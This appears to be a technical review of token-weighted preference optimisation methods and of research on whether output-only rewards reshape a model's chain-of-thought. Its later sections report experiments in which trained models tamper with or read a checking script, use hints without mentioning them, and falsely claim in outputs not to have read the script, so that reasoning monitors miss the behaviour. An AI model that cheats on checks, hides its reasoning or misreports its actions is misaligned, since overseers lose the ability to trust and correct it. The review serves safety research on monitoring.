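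Noise is one likely reason. Zhao and colleagues measured how much each token's implicit reward varied between checkpoints in the second half of training. This variance had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the reference model's entropy, so rewards tended to be least stable where the reference model spread its probability across many possible tokens. A large implicit reward may therefore reflect this entropy rather than the token's importance.

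The ranking of tokens also changes during training. Zhao and colleagues selected the fifth of tokens with the largest implicit rewards, positive or negative, early and late in a DPO run, and found that the two selections overlapped by 56%. They treat this as little overlap, although two unrelated selections of that size would share only about 20%. They also found that the ranking grew steadily closer to the final one, and infer that it is noisy mainly early in training. But the last checkpoint always matches itself perfectly, so the trend alone doesn't show that the final ranking is right.

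Their method, Se-DPO, updates the weight of each token as training goes on. A small network computes the weight from two inputs,

$$c_t = f_\phi\big(|\hat r_t|,\, H_{\mathrm{ref},t}\big)$$

where $\hat r_t$ is the implicit token reward and $H_{\mathrm{ref},t}$ is the reference model's entropy. The weights in each response average 1. In a separate run with this method, the overlap between the most heavily weighted fifth of tokens early and late in training was only 33.6%.

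On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Se-DPO had a win rate of 50.6% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 40.8% for DPO. But the model's MT-Bench score fell from 7.9 to 6.9 with Se-DPO, while it rose to 8.2 with DPO. A version of Se-DPO with fixed token weights reached only 41.2% on AlpacaEval 2, which Zhao and colleagues take as evidence that credit has to be updated as the model changes. But they fixed those weights at the end of a short warm-up, when the implicit rewards were still close to zero. A fairer comparison would fix them at the values from a finished DPO run, which is roughly what SePO does with its oracle.

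### Giving tokens different weights

Se-DPO and the other methods discussed here replace the DPO margin with a weighted one, sometimes with further terms:

$$\beta \sum_t w_{w,t} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_{w,t} \mid s_{w,t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_{w,t} \mid s_{w,t})} \;-\; \beta \sum_t w_{l,t} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_{l,t} \mid s_{l,t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_{l,t} \mid s_{l,t})}$$

Ordinary DPO sets every weight $w$ to 1. The methods differ in where they get the weights.

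**Two contrasting models.** Liu, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *TIS-DPO*, argue that DPO would be most stable if every token in a response had the same expected reward, and use the weights to correct for the differences. They compare a model $\pi^+$ that favours good responses with a model $\pi^-$ that favours bad ones:

$$w_t = k \exp\!\Big(\mu \cdot \mathrm{clamp}\Big(\log\frac{\pi^+(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi^-(y_t \mid s_t)},\, L,\, U\Big)\Big)$$

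The clamp keeps the log-ratio between $L$ and $U$, and $k$ and $\mu$ are constants, with $\mu$ positive for chosen responses and negative for rejected ones. The method therefore puts the most weight on the best tokens of the chosen response and the worst tokens of the rejected one. With $k = 1$, $\mu = \pm 1$ and limits of −0.5 and 1.5, the weights run from 0.61 to 4.48 in the chosen response and from 0.22 to 1.65 in the rejected one. The two models can be one model with opposite prompts, two models that imitate the chosen and the rejected responses, or two DPO models, one trained with the labels swapped. Liu and colleagues report gains in harmlessness, helpfulness and summarisation, with the DPO pair working best. The DPO version computes its weights from implicit rewards, so the ambiguity in those rewards carries over to the weights.

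**Learned masks.** In SparsePO, Christopoulou and colleagues train a small network together with the model. For each layer $l$, it computes a mask from the reference model's hidden vector $h_t^{(l)}$:

$$m_t^{(l)} = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(h_t^{(l)} \cdot a^{(l)} + b^{(l)}\big)$$

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, and $a^{(l)}$ and $b^{(l)}$ are learned. A second step combines the layers into one weight per token, and many tokens get a weight of exactly zero. In the film-review experiment, about 80% of the reward weights were zero at the start of training, but the share later fell to as little as 20%, depending on $\beta$. Christopoulou and colleagues suggest that the mask first selects the most informative tokens and then adds others. But the network learns by lowering the preference loss, so it may also favour tokens that make the two responses easy to separate, whether or not those tokens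 are the reason for the preference. Christopoulou and colleagues tested several kinds of tasks and report gains over other methods of up to two percentage points on reasoning.

**Gradients and position.** Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Importance Guided Direct Preference Optimization*, call their method TI-DPO. It measures how strongly each token's embedding, the vector through which the token enters the network, affects the model's highest logit at the end of the response. With $I_t$ as the ℓ1 norm of that gradient, the weight is

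$$w_t = \lambda \frac{I_t}{\sum_s I_s} + (1-\lambda)\exp\!\Big(-\tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\frac{t - (T-1)/2}{T/4}\Big)^2\Big)$$

The highest logit marks the model's own best guess at the next token. It doesn't depend on the preference label, so $I_t$ measures influence on the text rather than on the preference judgment. The second term is a bell curve that favours the middle of the response, to make up for language models' tendency to neglect it. At the first token the curve is only about a seventh of its peak, which would be a poor weighting for a refusal. Yang and colleagues report a leading average score of 62.3 across their tests, but TI-DPO also adds a second loss based on newly generated responses, so the score can't be attributed to the weights alone.

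**Attention.** Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention*, ask the reference model to judge which of the two responses is better. Their method, AttentionPO, records how much attention the model pays to each token of the responses when it produces its one-token verdict. If $a_t$ is the token's share of the attention to its response, averaged over both orders of presentation, the weight is

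$$w_t = T\,a_t$$

The most heavily weighted tokens include "Yes", "No", "True" and "False". These could be the tokens that decide short answers, or the model may attend to them because they look like verdicts. Huang and colleagues note that researchers dispute whether attention explains a model's output, and they don't assume that it does. They also reset the first token's weight to the average, because models attend heavily to it for reasons unrelated to its content. In a refusal, the first token matters most, and this reset would hide its importance.

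On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, AttentionPO had a length-controlled win rate of 60.8% on AlpacaEval, against 49.0% for DPO, but scored slightly lower than DPO on Arena-Hard. Both tests use a judge model. On a model that had only been through supervised fine-tuning, AttentionPO scored 49.7% on Arena-Hard, against 38.5% for DPO, but slightly lower than DPO on AlpacaEval.

Moving reward from one token to another also no longer cancels out when the tokens have unequal weights. The rewards (0, 0, 2) and (1, 1, 0) both sum to 2, but with weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 2, their weighted totals are 4 and 1. The weighted loss therefore depends on how credit is divided among tokens, which the preferences can't determine.

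The methods' derivations give a large weight different meanings. SparsePO and AttentionPO derive it from a stronger KL penalty, which should keep important tokens close to the reference model. Zhao and colleagues derive it from a weaker penalty, which should let important tokens move further, although their reward formula implies dividing by $c_t$ instead of multiplying by it. In the gradient, a larger weight increases the token's contribution.

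### Should matching tokens count for more or for less?

Two responses to the same prompt usually have much in common. In *Optimal Transport-Based Token Weighting scheme for Enhanced Preference Optimization*, Li, Huzhang and colleagues (2025) give more weight to the parts the responses share. They reason that there are many ways to phrase an answer, so the parts that appear in both responses are probably the ones that address the question.

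Their method, OTPO, uses optimal transport, which finds the cheapest way to move a quantity from one set of points to another. The cost of matching token $i$ of the chosen response with token $j$ of the rejected one is the distance between their hidden vectors. OTPO looks for the plan $\Gamma$ that minimises

$$\sum_{i,j} \Gamma_{ij}\,\lVert h_{w,i} - h_{l,j} \rVert + \epsilon_1 \sum_{i,j}\Gamma_{ij}\log\Gamma_{ij} + \epsilon_2\, D(\Gamma)$$

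The second term spreads out the matches, and $D(\Gamma)$ penalises weights that are far from DPO's equal weights. A token's weight is the total of its matches, $w_{w,i} \propto \sum_j \Gamma_{ij}$, scaled so that the weights in each response add up to the length of the shorter response. A token with a close counterpart in the other response gets more weight. In Li and colleagues' example, the chosen response begins "The capital of France is Paris,". "Paris" has a weight of 1.24, which is less than the comma after it (1.28) and "The" (1.48).

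Dutulescu and colleagues describe AAO, a method with the opposite rule. It compares the tokens' input embeddings and gives less weight to tokens with a close match in the other response, because DPO would raise the probability of the same content in one response and lower it in the other. Dutulescu and colleagues point out that input embeddings ignore context, so a wrong "2" in a calculation counts as shared if a correct "2" appears anywhere in the other response.

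The two rules define importance differently. If both responses name Paris, the word is essential to the answer, but it can't explain why a labeler preferred one response to the other. AAO's rule makes more sense here. But hidden vectors also reflect a token's role in the sentence, so OTPO might match the two numbers in "make 12" and "make 14" and emphasise the tokens that differ in quality. AAO might emphasise them too, because their embeddings differ. When both responses have the same token after the same preceding text, and it has equal weight in both, it has no effect on training because the gradients cancel.

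Dutulescu and colleagues' own method, GAW-PO, asks whether penalising a rejected token would interfere with learning the chosen response. It leaves the chosen tokens' weights at 1. For each rejected token with gradient $g_t$, it computes

$$s_t = \max\big(\langle g_t, g_{\mathrm{pair}}\rangle,\, \langle g_t, g_{\mathrm{global}}\rangle\big), \qquad w_t = \sigma\!\left(-\frac{s_t}{\max_{t'} |s_{t'}|}\right)$$

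where $g_{\mathrm{pair}}$ is the gradient of the chosen response in the same pair, adjusted so that surprising tokens don't dominate it, and $g_{\mathrm{global}}$ is the average over all chosen responses. A rejected token that pulls the parameters in the same direction as good responses gets a lower weight. The weights stay between 0.27 and 0.73. This targets the gradient overlap that Yuan and colleagues blamed for the falling probability of chosen responses. It measures the side effects of a penalty, which is not the same as finding the words that a labeler objected to.

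### What a better benchmark score shows

Most of these methods beat DPO in their developers' own experiments. Two of the groups also ran other groups' methods. The table gives Dutulescu and colleagues' average scores on 11 tests of mathematics, reasoning, code and knowledge, and Huang and colleagues' length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval for Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

| Training | Dutulescu and colleagues | Huang and colleagues |
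|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 39.86 | 33.60 |
| DPO | 41.02 | 49.02 |
| SimPO | 40.63 | 56.79 |
| TI-DPO | 40.91 | 35.41 |
| TIS-DPO | 41.34 | – |
| AAO | 40.52 | – |
| OTPO | – | 51.26 |
| AttentionPO | – | 60.77 |
| GAW-PO | 41.99 | – |

Each group's method came first in its own comparison. TI-DPO did worse than DPO in both comparisons, though Dutulescu and colleagues tested it without its second loss. SimPO, which weights all the tokens in a response equally, scored over five points higher than OTPO on AlpacaEval. The table doesn't settle the dispute over matching tokens, because OTPO and AAO appear in different columns.

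Token weights also change the total size of the update, which accounts for much of OTPO's improvement over DPO. Li and colleagues compared OTPO with a version that weighted all tokens within a response equally and gave both responses the same total weight. The length-controlled win rate was 48.14% for DPO, 52.60% for the equal-weight version, and 53.37% for OTPO. About 85% of the gain therefore came from giving both responses the same total weight, and less than a percentage point came from weighting tokens differently.

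GAW-PO's lead over DPO in the table is also hard to interpret, because it trained with a learning rate five times as high. When Dutulescu and colleagues used the same learning rate for both, the two methods performed similarly at the larger values of $\beta$. Below 0.02 they diverged, and at 0.002 DPO lost nearly all its performance while GAW-PO reached its best result. At that setting they ran two controls:

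| Weights on rejected tokens | Average of 11 tests | HumanEval+ (code) |
|---|---|---|
| GAW-PO | 47.82 | 75.35 |
| The same weight for every token | 45.73 | 62.40 |
| Random weights | 44.46 | 53.88 |

Halving the penalty on every rejected token prevented most of DPO's collapse. GAW-PO still scored 2.09 points higher, which is better evidence for choosing between tokens than OTPO's result. But more than half of that difference comes from HumanEval+. On that test, using two average gradients instead of one lowered GAW-PO's score by 12 points to 63.01, close to the score with equal weights. Because such a small change to the method had so large an effect, the result is weak evidence that the weights found the right tokens.

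The random weights were also spread evenly from 0 to 1, a much wider range than GAW-PO's, and this extra variation could explain their poor result. A closer control would shuffle GAW-PO's own weights within each response, which would keep their range and total the same but break their link to particular tokens.

Even if token weights worked better than shuffled weights, that would show only that the weighting helps training, not that it identifies the tokens labelers care about. In Meng and colleagues' RLVR experiments, training improved about equally whether the weighting emphasised the tokens that had changed most or those that had changed least. Giving a token less weight may help because its gradient is noisy or disturbs other predictions, even if a labeler cares a great deal about that token.

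### Checking credit against marked errors

A more direct check would be to ask people to mark the words that decided their judgment and see whether a method gives those words more credit. Dutulescu and colleagues come closest to this by listing the errors in three rejected responses. In the drug-combination example, the weights were high on the first piece of the gene's name, where the false combination begins, and low on the pieces that complete its two names. In a chemistry answer, "acid" had a low weight where it was correct and a high one where it was wrong. This is encouraging, but three examples can't show how often the method is right, and the researchers who designed it also listed the errors.

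A larger test would need independent annotators and simple rankings for comparison. For example, ranking tokens by $1 - \pi$ might find many errors just because errors often have low probability. If implicit rewards or gradient alignment did no better than that ranking, they would add little to what the softmax formula already gives.

Human marks can also be ambiguous. If a model answers the question about three packs of four pens with "Four packs of four pens make 16", an annotator who checks the result will mark "16", and one who reads the working will mark "Four". A researcher could instead replace one token at a time, sample new continuations and have them judged. This test would assign nearly all the blame to "Four", since the rest of the sentence follows from it. It would also be the most direct way to find deciding tokens.

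## Does judging only the final answer leave the reasoning unchanged?

In "Four packs of four pens make 16", the 16 is wrong because of the first word, "Four". Reasoning models separate the working further from the answer, and developers can hide the reasoning trace, or chain of thought, from the judge. Many have expected that hiding it would prevent training from shaping the reasoning to suit the judge.

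OpenAI has relied on this idea most openly. In March 2025, it reported that reasoning models often state plainly in their reasoning that they plan to cheat on a task. When training penalises the reasoning, models can learn to hide such plans and still cheat. According to *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (Drori, Marks and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI therefore proposed training only against monitors that read the output and cannot see the reasoning. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes the reasoning trace as a private space where a model can think without punishment. DeepSeek-AI applied a similar idea to R1, whose helpfulness reward model assessed only the final summary.

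Judging only the final answer is still expected to change the reasoning. OpenAI notes that reinforcement learning searches for whatever reasoning helps the model reach a high-reward answer, and RLVR would achieve little if it didn't. But penalizing something in the answer isn't expected to remove it from the reasoning.

### Penalties on the output alone

Rewarding or penalising only the output can change the reasoning that comes before it, an effect Drori and colleagues call feedback spillover. The same group first reported it in a research note, *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* (Marks, Drori and colleagues, 2025). They trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on text puzzles. In one puzzle, the model had to work out whether a new object would set off a detector, then give its answer with a short explanation. Training penalised the word "detector" only in the explanation,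 but in some runs the word also disappeared completely from the reasoning.

In another puzzle, the model had to find the size of the largest "island" of 1s in a grid and submit it to a checking script. The researchers changed the expected answer by a random amount, so the model could succeed only by tampering with the script or reading the answer from it. The script stored the answer in a variable called GROUND_TRUTH. When training penalised the phrase "ground truth" in the output, the phrase almost vanished from the reasoning too, and the model did just as well on the task. But part of this drop was rewording, as the model typically wrote "answer" instead. In one example, its reasoning still included the fact that the verifier expected 22.

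To rule out an effect on single phrases, the researchers replaced the phrase penalty with a language model that judged whether the output talked about reading the script. This judge saw neither the reasoning nor the model's commands. Early in training, the model mentioned in its reasoning that the script contained the answer. Later, it simply worked through the grid again. In many responses, it claimed in the output that it couldn't read the script, even though it read the script in the same turn.

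The model solved 82.6% of the puzzles after training with this judge's penalty, compared with 93.8% after training without a penalty. In one run four times as long, it solved 87%, and the judge's score for mentions of the script in the reasoning fell to 0.05. The researchers recorded that score but didn't train on it.

Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, pointed out in a comment on the research note that this form of cheating takes little or no reasoning, and that a model trained on a single task can learn habits specific to that task. The researchers agreed, but replied that they had not searched hard for the effect. The two phrases were the first they tried, and they needed only a few attempts to write the judge's instructions.

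The later paper covers three tasks with larger models in two of them. Its results are averages over ten runs.

| Task | Model | What training penalised in the output | Effect on the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzle with the answer stored in a script | Qwen3-8B | The word "verifier", or any talk of reading the script | Fewer mentions, though the model nearly always submitted the right answer |
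| Factoring the derivative of a polynomial | A Qwen model with 14 billion parameters | The fully expanded derivative | The expanded derivative vanished |
| Question with a hint | Qwen3-4B | Any mention of the hint | Far fewer mentions, though the model still used the hint |

In the hint task, the researchers chose the "correct" answer at random and revealed it in a hint, such as a professor's opinion. The model could therefore do well only by using the hint, whether or not the hint appeared in its reasoning.

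The polynomial task is different. Suppose the problem is to differentiate $(x-1)^2(x+2)^3$. One method multiplies everything out to get the expanded form $5x^4+16x^3+3x^2-20x-4$ and then factors it. The product rule gives $(x-1)(x+2)^2(5x+1)$ without that intermediate step. Before training, the model didn't use the product rule even when its prompt contained worked examples. After training with the penalty, the expanded form no longer appeared in its reasoning.

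One reader objected that this can't be hidden reasoning. If the unwanted behaviour is writing the expanded derivative, and the reasoning doesn't contain it, the behaviour hasn't occurred and the penalty has worked. The researchers agreed. They said they had clarified this in the conference version, and that the word "obfuscate" in the title may have encouraged the misreading. They now treat the task as an example of an output penalty that greatly changes the kind of reasoning a model does. The task is therefore less relevant to whether models conceal things, but it is direct evidence that reasoning can change when training judges only the output.

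### Two routes from the output to the reasoning

Let $c$ be the reasoning trace and $o$ the output. The reward is the sum of a task reward and a penalty, $R_{\text{task}}(o) + R_{\text{pen}}(o)$, where the penalty is a negative number or zero. Both parts depend only on the output. The log-probability of everything the model writes is $\log\pi_\theta(c \mid x) + \log\pi_\theta(o \mid x, c)$, so the gradient of the expected reward has two terms:

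$$\mathbb{E}\big[(R_{\text{task}}+R_{\text{pen}})\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(c \mid x)\big] \;+\; \mathbb{E}\big[(R_{\text{task}}+R_{\text{pen}})\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(o \mid x, c)\big]$$

The left-hand term of the gradient acts on the reasoning, and the right-hand term acts on the output. The penalty appears in both terms, even though the judge never read the reasoning. Drori and colleagues use this gradient to derive two ways the penalty can spill over into the reasoning.

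**The conditional route** comes from the penalty in the reasoning term. The model writes its output after its reasoning, so it is more likely to mention a hint in the output if it mentioned the hint in the reasoning. Suppose the reasoning mentions the hint half the time, and the output mentions it with probability 0.8 when the reasoning does and 0.2 when it doesn't. If an output that mentions the hint receives a penalty of 1, the expected penalty is 0.8 when the reasoning mentions the hint and 0.2 when it doesn't. Training therefore makes the model less likely to mention the hint in its reasoning, in line with Young's covariance theorem.

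These are the same numbers as in the earlier example of a reasoning step before a harmful answer, so the push on the reasoning's logit is again 0.15 and the push on the output's is 0.16. Both parts start to change at about the same rate. If the model later learns to leave the hint out of the output whatever the reasoning contains, the expected penalty no longer depends on the reasoning, and the push on the reasoning stops. By then the reasoning may already have changed, and the penalty does not reverse that change.

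**The parametric route** works through the output term. The same parameters produce the reasoning and the output, so a habit trained into one can appear in the other, just as a change to the opening of a refusal can carry over to later words. This can happen even if the reasoning has no influence on the output.

The parametric route is easy to picture for a single word, because the model uses the same vector for "detector" wherever it might write the word. The experiments with a judge suggest that a model can also carry over a broader habit, such as not discussing how it found an answer.

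### Separating the two updates

Each route has its own remedy. To block the parametric route, Drori and colleagues use one model for the reasoning and another for the output, an arrangement they call "mind and face". It simplifies a proposal by the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. With parameters $\theta$ for the mind and $\phi$ for the face, the two gradients are

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(R_{\text{task}}+R_{\text{pen}})\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(c \mid x)\big] \quad\text{and}\quad \mathbb{E}\big[(R_{\text{task}}+R_{\text{pen}})\,\nabla_\phi\log\pi_\phi(o \mid x, c)\big]$$

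Changes to the face can no longer alter the mind's parameters, but the penalty still affects the mind's update. To block the conditional route, the researchers remove the penalty from the reasoning term, which they call reward targeting:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[R_{\text{task}}\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(c \mid x)\big] \;+\; \mathbb{E}\big[(R_{\text{task}}+R_{\text{pen}})\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(o \mid x, c)\big]$$

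The table shows what each arrangement leaves open.

| Training | Reward in the reasoning's update | Can output training change the reasoning's parameters? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Task and penalty | Yes |
| Separate models | Task and penalty | No |
| Reward targeting | Task only | Yes |
| Both remedies | Task only | No |

In the research note, separate models preserved the word "detector" in the reasoning in some runs but not in others, as we would expect if the conditional route was still available. With both remedies, spillover disappeared in the script task and the training reward stayed high. In the polynomial task, most of the expanded derivatives returned to the reasoning at the same training reward.

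The remedies worked less well in the hint task. Either one alone kept the hint visible in the reasoning but lowered the training reward. With both, the reasoning mentioned the hint about as often as it did without a penalty, but the reward was close to zero. The reward is the sum of the task score and the penalty, so it could be this low because of wrong answers, outputs that still mentioned the hint, or both.

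Using two models also takes more computation, because the face has to process the whole reasoning trace before it can continue, and more memory, because developers have to keep two sets of parameters loaded. The researchers put the upper limit at twice the computation of a single model, and their runs in the script task took 30% longer. A smaller face would reduce both the computation and the memory needed.

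Reward targeting is harder to apply to ordinary preference training because it needs a reward that can be split into a part that should train the reasoning and a part that should not. A preference for one whole answer over another is a single judgment that mixes correctness, tone and tact. Developers could train separate reward models for these qualities, but they would have to decide in advance which ones should train the reasoning.

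### Rewarding behaviour the prompt doesn't ask for

Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, ran a different test on larger models. They trained gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b and a Nemotron model with 30 billion parameters, and scored only the output. In each task, one copy of the model received a reward that matched the instructions, and another received a reward that favoured something else:

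- **Length:** the prompt set a word limit, and the reward favoured answers that exceeded it.
- **Judging:** the prompt asked for scores for two responses that people had rated equally good, and the reward favoured the response from Google's Gemini over the one from Anthropic's Claude.
- **Coding:** the prompt asked for a correct program, and the reward favoured programs that passed some of the tests but not all.

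Nearly all the answers in the first two tasks showed the rewarded behaviour, as did 59% to 67% of the programs in the coding task. With the matching reward, the rates were zero in the first two tasks and 11% to 15% in coding. But a strong language model that read only the reasoning detected the behaviour in just 18% of the cases where it occurred. In the length task, the models mostly reasoned about staying within the limit and then wrote up to three times the limit. In some coding runs, the reasoning shrank to phrases such as "Output code".

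The training method helps explain how reasoning about the word limit could survive. Yan and Hewitt's update, like DeepSeek-AI's, compares each response's reward with its group's average. The reward in the length task was either 0 or 1, so once all eight responses to a prompt exceed the limit, they have the same reward, every advantage is zero, and the prompt no longer contributes to the update. Before that, training systematically changes the reasoning only to the extent that the reasoning affects the output's length. If the model learns to write long outputs whatever it planned, its planning can stay the same.

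The reasoning did change in some ways that served the reward. In the judging task, it often ended with the score the model then gave, so it now reached a biased score without mentioning the bias. Yan and Hewitt also gave the reasoning from the length task to a model that had not been trained to write long answers. That model exceeded the limit about as often as it did when given reasoning that openly stated the goal, apparently because the reasoning listed many topics to cover. A reward on the output can therefore change the effect of the reasoning without changing its stated goal.

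This result doesn't require contradictory instructions. When Yan and Hewitt removed the word limit from the prompt, the reasoning still became harder to monitor for two of the three models. The exception was gpt-oss-120b, whose longer lists of topics gave the monitor a clue. *Do models say what they learn?* found a similar result in a smaller experiment on loan decisions. A chat model with 7 billion parameters learned to base its decisions entirely on attributes such as nationality, but its reasoning rarely mentioned them.

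In these experiments the reasoning became misleading because it stayed the same while the output changed, whereas in Drori and colleagues' experiments a change in the reasoning made it misleading. The reasoning a model learns depends on what it samples during training as well as on the reward. Yan and Hewitt showed this with a remedy in which another model inferred what the reward favoured from earlier outputs and their scores. They added that description to the prompt for half of the responses in a new training run, but computed the update as if it had not been there, so the model learned to mention the goal unprompted. The reward still depended only on the output, but the share of cases the monitor detected rose from 18% to 85%.

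OpenAI's measurements are more reassuring. OpenAI used 13 evaluations to track how well a monitor could predict a model's behaviour from its reasoning during two large reinforcement learning runs. The scores rose early in training and did not fall materially afterwards. OpenAI cautions that these are only two runs and that longer ones could differ. It also lists indirect pressures that could make reasoning less informative: limits on its length, random drift, and a tendency to avoid lines of thought that lead to low-reward answers. The last of these closely resembles the conditional route. The evaluations also measure only how informative the reasoning is, so the scores would not show a change in reasoning that left a monitor's predictions just as accurate.

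### When the judge reads the working

If the judge reads the reasoning, the reward depends directly on $c$, and neither separate models nor a target limited to the output can keep the judge's preferences from influencing the reasoning. Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, examined what those preferences might be. They took 50 questions from two sets of mathematics and reasoning problems and generated many responses to each. For each question, they picked two correct responses, one in which the model backtracked (stopped and revised an earlier step) and one in which it went straight to the answer. Gemini 2.0 Pro, standing in for a human annotator, chose the better response.

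It preferred the direct response in a substantial majority of cases, both with the instructions that Ouyang and colleagues had given their labelers and with a bare request to pick the better response. The backtracking responses were also longer, so the experiment can't separate a dislike of backtracking from a dislike of length. No people took part, and no model was trained on the choices, so the result shows which way such preferences would push a model's reasoning but not how much the reasoning would change.

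Readers have some reason to find backtracking tiresome. Zhao, Dai and Awasthi used Gemini 2.0 Pro to classify the backtracking in DeepSeek-R1's solutions and found that the vast majority served no purpose. They argue that a model can't predict when it will need to backtrack, so it does better to backtrack often, even if most of it turns out to be unnecessary.

Pairwise comparisons can hide this benefit. Suppose that solutions with backtracking are right 80% of the time and direct ones 60% of the time, independently of each other. A labeler picks the right solution when only one is right, and otherwise picks the direct one because it is tidier. The solution with backtracking wins only when it alone is right, which happens in 0.8 × 0.4 = 32% of pairs. A reward model that can distinguish the two styles but can't check the answers would learn to favour the direct style, even though direct solutions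 are right less often.

The comparison treats a slight preference for tidiness the same as a strong preference for being right. If a right answer were worth 1 point and tidiness 0.1, the average score would be 0.8 for backtracking and 0.7 for the direct style. Zhao, Dai and Awasthi prove more generally that, for some goals, any method that learns only from comparisons does much worse than the best achievable model, even with unlimited comparisons and no labeling errors. It does worse by a factor that grows with the number of strategies the model can choose from. They suggest telling labelers not to penalise unnecessary backtracking, or collecting a small number of numerical scores alongside the comparisons.

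An RLVR reward that checks only the final answer would favour backtracking in this example, because backtracking leads to more right answers. Annotators who couldn't see the working also couldn't object to the backtracking directly. Both are reasons to judge only the answer, whether or not doing so prevents spillover.

### What developers' judges have seen

Developers have not always managed to hide the reasoning from the grader. In a post on whether models can control what they write in their reasoning, Korbak, Carroll and Baker of OpenAI cited the company's commitment not to apply optimization pressure directly to the reasoning of its frontier models. In May 2026, OpenAI disclosed in *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* that it had accidentally graded the reasoning in some training runs for GPT-5.4 Thinking and several of its Instant and mini models. It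 found no clear loss of monitorability but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. The safety research group Redwood Research mostly agreed in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*.

Anthropic reported a similar error in its April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview. In about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes, the code that computed the reward, which sometimes included preference models, could read the reasoning. The affected episodes involved operating graphical interfaces, office work and a small set of science and mathematics tasks. The error also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic does not know whether it significantly changed Mythos Preview's reasoning. For the later models Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic put the share at 2.7% or more, according to the trading platform Webull.

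Rewards given to earlier models can also affect a model's reasoning. Early in its training, Mythos Preview imitated transcripts from earlier models, which had learned from still earlier ones. Anthropic says this chain goes back to models that had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. Even if a new reward scored only the final answer, the model would start with reasoning habits that an older reward helped to form.

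In Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Ryan Greenblatt guesses that these accidents are not the main reason Anthropic's models put less of their thinking into their reasoning than OpenAI's do. He suspects that Anthropic's models don't distinguish strongly between the reasoning and the output, and sometimes think in the output, so pressure on one affects the other. If so, the parametric route matters in production models as well as in small ones. Nobody has tested this guess with a controlled experiment on those models.

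Redwood Research also suggests catching such accidents by changing only the reasoning in a finished response and checking whether the reward changes. This test would detect a judge that reads the reasoning, but not spillover, which can happen even when the judge sees only the final answer.

### When the reasoning should stay as it was

On this account, the reasoning is free of systematic pressure from a judgment only if the judge can't read it, the expected judgment doesn't depend on which reasoning the model writes, and updates to the output don't also change the reasoning through shared parameters. Ordinary RLVR on mathematics fails the second condition by design, since better reasoning leads to more right answers. A penalty on the answer's wording comes closer to meeting it, if the model can avoid the penalized wording when it writes the answer, whatever its reasoning contained.

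Whether a penalised topic disappears from the reasoning also depends on how much the model needs to write it down. Suppose a right answer adds 1 to the reward and mentioning the hint in the output subtracts 1. Working through the hint in the reasoning raises the chance of such a mention from 0.1 to 0.3. If it also raises the chance of a right answer from 0.4 to 0.9, the expected reward rises from 0.3 to 0.6, and training favours writing the hint down. But if the model can use the hint without writing about it, and is right 90% of the time either way, writing about it lowers the expected reward from 0.8 to 0.6, and training favours leaving it out.

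Drori and colleagues' results fit this pattern. Their models mostly left out reasoning that they could do without writing it out, and the researchers say that their findings don't contradict earlier work in which models kept showing the reasoning they needed for a task. But shared parameters can suppress even useful reasoning until the loss in task reward outweighs this effect, which may explain the lower success rate with the judge in the script task.

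Neither Drori and colleagues nor Yan and Hewitt used a reward model trained on people's preferences. Such preferences often concern tone, length and layout, which a model can largely decide while writing the answer. For these preferences, the conditional route should be weak, and any change in the reasoning's style would come mainly from shared parameters. Preferences about substance, such as whether to help with a request, should change the reasoning more, because a reasoning model often works out what to do while reasoning.

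## Do refusals and answers depend on the reasoning written before them?

When a judge reads only the final answer, training puts systematic pressure on the reasoning only to the extent that the reasoning affects that answer, apart from changes that arrive through shared parameters. If the model always reaches the same answer, there is no such pressure, even when the answer depends entirely on the reasoning, because training has no differing answers to compare. The amount of pressure therefore depends on how much different reasoning would change the answer and how often the model writes different reasoning.

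### Holding the reasoning fixed

In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2026) gave 2,446 harmful or borderline requests to four open reasoning models. Each model wrote five reasoning traces per request and five final responses after each trace. A judge model that saw only the request and the final response scored each response from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full compliance).

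For each request, they compared the standard deviation of all 25 scores with the average standard deviation of the five scores that share a trace. The table gives the averages over all requests.

| Model | Average score | Standard deviation, same request | Standard deviation, same request and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.621 | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.645 | 0.230 | 0.118 |
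| Qwen3-8B | 0.484 | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.228 | 0.045 | 0.003 |

For some requests, the score depended entirely on the reasoning. When the distilled Llama model was asked for help with identity theft, its five traces led to average scores of 0, 1, 0, 1 and 0, and all responses that followed the same trace got the same score. The variance in scores is 0.24, all of it between traces.

The averages are harder to interpret, because five scores tend to have a smaller standard deviation than 25 even if the reasoning has no effect. If a model complies with a request 10% of the time regardless of its reasoning, the standard deviation will average about 0.28 over 25 responses and 0.17 over five. Qwen3-8B's drop is proportionally the same, so its averages alone are weak evidence that the reasoning matters, although the trace did determine the outcome for some of its requests too. The drop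 for gpt-oss-20b, more than 90%, is too large to explain this way.

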